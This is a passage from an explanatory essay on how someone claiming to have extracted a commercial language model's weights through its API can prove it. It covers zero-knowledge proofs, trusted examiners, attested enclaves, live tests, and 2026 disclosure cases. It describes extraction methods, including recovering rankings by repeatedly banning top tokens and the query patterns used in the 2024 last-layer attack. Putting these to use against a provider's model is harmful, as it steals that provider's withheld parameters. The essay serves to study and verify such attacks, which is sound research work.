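2. The verifier picks an unpredictable prompt, chooses more than h tokens at random, and gets their logprobs from the API.
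3. The prover finds a hidden vector x and proves in zero knowledge that the committed W′, multiplied by x, matches the logprobs within an agreed limit, up to a constant.

The order of the steps and the column limit serve the same purposes as in the random probe, and padding can again hide the exact hidden dimension. Unlike the probe, this version works even if the provider hasn't committed to its weights.

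Most of the work in the proof is multiplying W′ by x. For the complete vocabulary, this takes about 26 million multiplications for Pythia-70M (50,304 × 512) and about 411 million for Olmo 3 8B (100,352 × 4,096). Running all of Olmo 3 8B takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per prompt token, so proving a fit to the last layer takes at least twenty times less work than proving an answer from the full model. Testing only 2h tokens would reduce the 411 million to about 34 million.

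A ranking proof would use the same multiplication and then show that each token in the ranking scores higher than the next. A complete ranking from Olmo 3 8B would require 100,351 comparisons. The prover would solve the linear program outside the proof.

An ellipse proof would add only a few thousand multiplications to check the length of the hidden vector, but it needs another safeguard. In Finlayson and colleagues' tests, the ellipsoid comes from the model's own weights. Here the prover would supply it, and could choose one that fits almost anything. LayerNorm subtracts the average from the hidden vector before rescaling it, so all the outputs lie on a flat slice of the column space. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the first coordinate of every output is 1. The very long ellipse

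a² + 0.0001b² = 1

passes extremely close to (1, 0.3), (1, −0.7) and every similar point, although the prover has learned nothing about where along the slice the outputs can fall. The proof would therefore have to limit how elongated the ellipsoid can be, or check the ellipsoid within the slice.

### Getting outputs to test

The main obstacle is that few commercial APIs still return the outputs these tests need. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered logprobs, and only for a few models. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* later found that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned some logprobs with reasoning turned off. Requests for more than one alternative token often caused server errors, though one developer got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

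OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support logprobs. OpenAI says customers can still turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but its release notes for those models don't mention logprobs. Even 20 logprobs would be far too few for a linear test, and a change OpenAI made in March 2024 blocked the cheap way of collecting more.

Rankings are easier to obtain because they don't require logprobs. If an API always returns the most likely token and lets customers ban tokens, a customer can record the first answer, ban it, resend the prompt, and repeat. When Carlini and colleagues studied OpenAI's API, it allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens per request, so this method would have stopped at the top 301. Those 301 tokens might be enough to expose a matrix of random numbers, at least for a small model, but they would not have been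 enough to distinguish Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version, which took 2,481.

A provider could deliberately publish rankings, but complete ones would leak much of what it wants to hide. Finlayson and colleagues replaced the logits in the 2024 attack with each token's position in the ranking and applied the same decomposition. This revealed the hidden dimension of Pythia-70M and an approximate column space, which became more accurate as they added rankings. The method works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together tend to do the same in the rankings. Their best recovered matrix was still too inaccurate to pass the ranking test. It became unable to produce genuine rankings at around k = 360 to 390, a smaller k than for the model's own final checkpoint.

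Shorter rankings can identify a model without revealing its last layer. For Pythia-70M, the researchers put the useful range at roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens, and they suggest a ranking length k equal to the hidden dimension h as a cautious choice. A provider that wants to keep h secret should pick a different length in that range, because anyone who knew of the suggestion could infer h from k.

No major provider is known to publish such rankings for a closed model. For now, an extractor who has only the output matrix can run the test only if the provider supplies complete outputs, or if somebody saved authenticated ones while the API still returned them.

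## Showing the attack to an examiner

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the recovered parameters from everyone, but they work only if the provider has committed to its weights or the API returns suitable outputs. If neither condition holds, a prover can show the evidence to a trusted examiner, who reports only the verdict. Readers then have to judge whether the examiner is competent to check the claim, independent of both sides, able to see the real evidence, and free to publish an unwelcome result.

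An examiner can compare the prover's extracted parameters with the provider's originals, or watch the prover extract a different model. The procedures below are suggestions and do not come from published work.

### Comparing the two copies

In a comparison, the examiner does what OpenAI did for Carlini's team in 2024, but without a stake in the answer.

1. All three agree on a criterion, a threshold and the number of attempts, and on what the examiner will publish after a pass or a fail.
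2. Each side publishes a salted hash of its copy, so that it can't substitute another one later.
3. Both sides give the examiner their copies and salts.
4. The examiner runs the provider's copy on fresh prompts and checks that its answers match the API's, apart from normal variation.
5. The examiner aligns the two copies, measures the remaining difference, announces the verdict and deletes both.

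Step 4 guards against a provider that hands over the wrong file. It requires the whole model, which few providers would release, so the examiner would probably have to work on the provider's premises. If the claim concerns only the output matrix, the provider could hand over that layer alone, which for babbage would be about 200 megabytes at 16 bits per entry. But a single layer can't answer prompts, so the examiner couldn't carry out step 4.

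The prover can stay anonymous, because only the examiner needs to deal with them. The provider can still refuse to take part, but once it has agreed to the terms, it can't hide a passing result.

Passing shows only that the prover has the parameters. The examiner could look for the prover's queries in the provider's logs, but someone with a leaked copy could cheaply send the same queries as cover.

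### A program in place of a person

The two sides can give their copies to a program instead of showing them to anyone. Some processors can run a program in memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that is built into the chip and certified by the chip's maker. This signed statement is called an attestation.

Both sides would first agree on the comparison program and each compute its hash. When the program starts, it generates a key for receiving encrypted files, and the processor includes that key in the attestation. Each side checks the attestation, encrypts its copy of the parameters with the key and sends it to the program. The program compares the copies and signs a statement containing the salted hashes and the word "pass" or "fail".

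Two-party computation would also keep both copies private, but it is much slower and convinces only the participants, whereas anyone can check a signed attestation.

This approach requires trusting the chip's maker and the code. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, often with physical access to the machine, so neither side should host it. The program could also contain mistakes like those in Google's checking program that let Trail of Bits forge a proof.

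### Extracting a fresh model

A live test replaces the provider's model with one the prover has never seen.

1. The examiner trains a new model and keeps its weights on an isolated machine.
2. The examiner puts the model behind an API that imitates the provider's, with the same outputs, rounding and limits.
3. The prover gets an ordinary customer account and a fixed number of queries.
4. The prover returns the recovered parameters, and the examiner compares them with the true ones.

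In a live test, nobody but the examiner has held the weights before the attack, so the attacker can't have copied them from a leaked file. A comparison or a zero-knowledge proof about hidden weights doesn't rule out a leak, so only a live test shows that the method works.

Cryptographers can test some attacks in much the same way. In *some notes about anthropics new results*, Matthew Green gives the example of an attack on the signature scheme HAWK that takes a few hours against a weaker version. He contrasts this with a subtler, harder-to-check result that speeds up an attack on the cipher AES. A computer-checked proof can help with that kind of result, but experts may still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

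A new model takes more care to make than a new key. Multiplying an open model's output matrix by a random invertible matrix isn't enough to disguise it, because the comparison ignores such changes and the prover could submit the published matrix. Light fine-tuning isn't much better, because it leaves most of the column space unchanged, as Yang and Wu's tests on Gemma showed. A network of random numbers would be new, but it might be easier to attack than a trained one.

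The test model should also be close to the target in size, unless the attack is known to scale well. For example, the ellipsoid calculation that Finlayson and colleagues completed at a hidden dimension of 64 would take about 69 billion times as long at 4,096. The 2024 attack on the last layer scales far better because doubling the hidden dimension only doubles the number of queries. For that attack, success at half the target's width would be good evidence.

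A live test exposes the method to the examiner. In the query log of the 2024 attack, an expert would see repeated requests with a large bias on four tokens and could work out the rest of the method. A prover who wants to keep the method secret therefore needs the examiner to promise confidentiality.

Passing a live test doesn't show that the prover has the provider's parameters, or ever attacked its model. But the test doesn't need the provider's cooperation, and even a team that has deleted its data, like Carlini's, could take it. If a prover passes both a live test and a comparison, there is little reason to suspect a leak.

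### What open models already show

If the method is public, success on open-weight models serves much the same purpose as a live test. Carlini's team already had the weights of its six open models, but a reader who suspects that having them helped can train a small model and attack that instead. An examiner would add little, except perhaps a more realistic API, because experiments on open models don't reproduce the quirks of a provider's servers, such as the inconsistent answers that Finlayson's team got from OpenAI.

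If the method is secret, results on open models provide almost no evidence that it works, because the prover could have downloaded the weights. In that case, the examiner needs to test it on a fresh model.

### What OpenAI's bounty confirmed

Two disclosures from 2026 show how far outsiders can rely on someone who has seen withheld evidence, though neither involved model extraction. In September, researchers at the security company Hacktron reported that they had reached an internal OpenAI code repository. According to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), they avoided looking at sensitive information and proved their access by creating a harmless pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500 for it.

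The payment confirms that OpenAI accepted the flaw as real. By itself, it doesn't confirm that the researchers reached the repository or that they left sensitive files alone, because a company can pay for a flaw regardless of what anyone did with it. The pull request is better evidence of access, but it was in an internal repository that the public couldn't see.

OpenAI had the expertise and records to check the report, and it could publish what it liked. It was not independent, but it had an interest in playing the incident down, so the payment is a credible admission.

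Hacktron's researchers could use a pull request to show what they were able to do without taking anything. An extractor has no equivalent, because extraction leaves only queries on the provider's systems and the evidence of success is the stolen data itself.

### The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

The other case began on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the three bodies as saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

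In between, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had vouched for the finding. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies that partner as the NSA. Martin doesn't report whether the NCSC saw the mathematics or only a description of it, or whether its own experts checked it, so Whitehouse may have been repeating the NSA's assessment rather than giving a second opinion.

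The companies' statement offers some further support, since researchers at each found weaknesses separately. This would be strong evidence if they had found the same weakness, but Anthropic doesn't specify that they did, and both companies are withholding the exact timelines. The companies also consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements that the companies and the administration issued on 5 December as coordinated.

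Independent experts had nothing to check. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offers three possible explanations: a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, a better attack for quantum computers, or better error correction for quantum computers. He adds that no public information favours any of them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy. In a post that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details.

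Anthropic was more open that week with another set of results, on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company showed draft papers to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government. On 30 November it published the papers, and the cryptographers issued a statement that there was no short-term danger. Other experts could then check the papers and the statement.

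| Confirmer | Competence | Independence | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | high | worked with the companies on disclosure; many cryptographers distrust it | the companies' private disclosures | could announce the finding but gave no details |
| NCSC | high | relied on the NSA for the information | a classified briefing of unknown depth | called the finding valid but would not name the algorithms |
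| Outside cryptographers, on the lattice papers | high | outside Anthropic, which gave them the drafts | the draft papers | issued a public statement |

The companies' actions are better evidence for the secret findings than officials' statements. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Mowshowitz also records that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Like OpenAI's API change in 2024, these steps are burdensome, which suggests the firms believe the weakness is real.

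However, precautions can reveal part of a secret. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. A model provider that changes its API after an examiner's verdict may likewise show others where the leak was.

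Even the lattice papers had a small leak. The day before they came out, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the main one, posted an unsalted hash of its title. Mowshowitz notes that someone had recovered the title from the hash by the next morning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have recently given some outsiders much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works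 within an agreed scope.

The stated purpose of evaluators' employee-like access at Anthropic is to assess the company's models and safety practices, which doesn't obviously cover an outsider's claim to have copied a model. That access also might not include the weights, since a careful company keeps them from most employees. Comparing the claimed copy with the original would therefore probably need a separate agreement, as it would under OpenAI's agreed scopes. The evaluators wouldn't have to handle the weights, because they could watch the company's engineers run an agreed program on both copies.

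The evaluators' independence is in dispute. Anthropic requires that they hold no equity in the company they assess, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and some METR staff, by METR's own account, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Social ties matter less in a comparison than in a judgement about risk, because a second examiner can repeat the calculation. Revocable access is the greater concern, since a company could end the arrangement before an unwelcome verdict.

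An examiner could probably publish a verdict but not the evidence behind it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR freely shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On the same terms, a company could in principle redact the verdict too, although METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made. OpenAI can also redact confidential information, and it can ask for delays, which would give it time to fix its API.

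An evaluator could avoid these restrictions by running a live test on its own model, outside the company. Other evaluators could then repeat the test with new models. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said of METR's new role that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.
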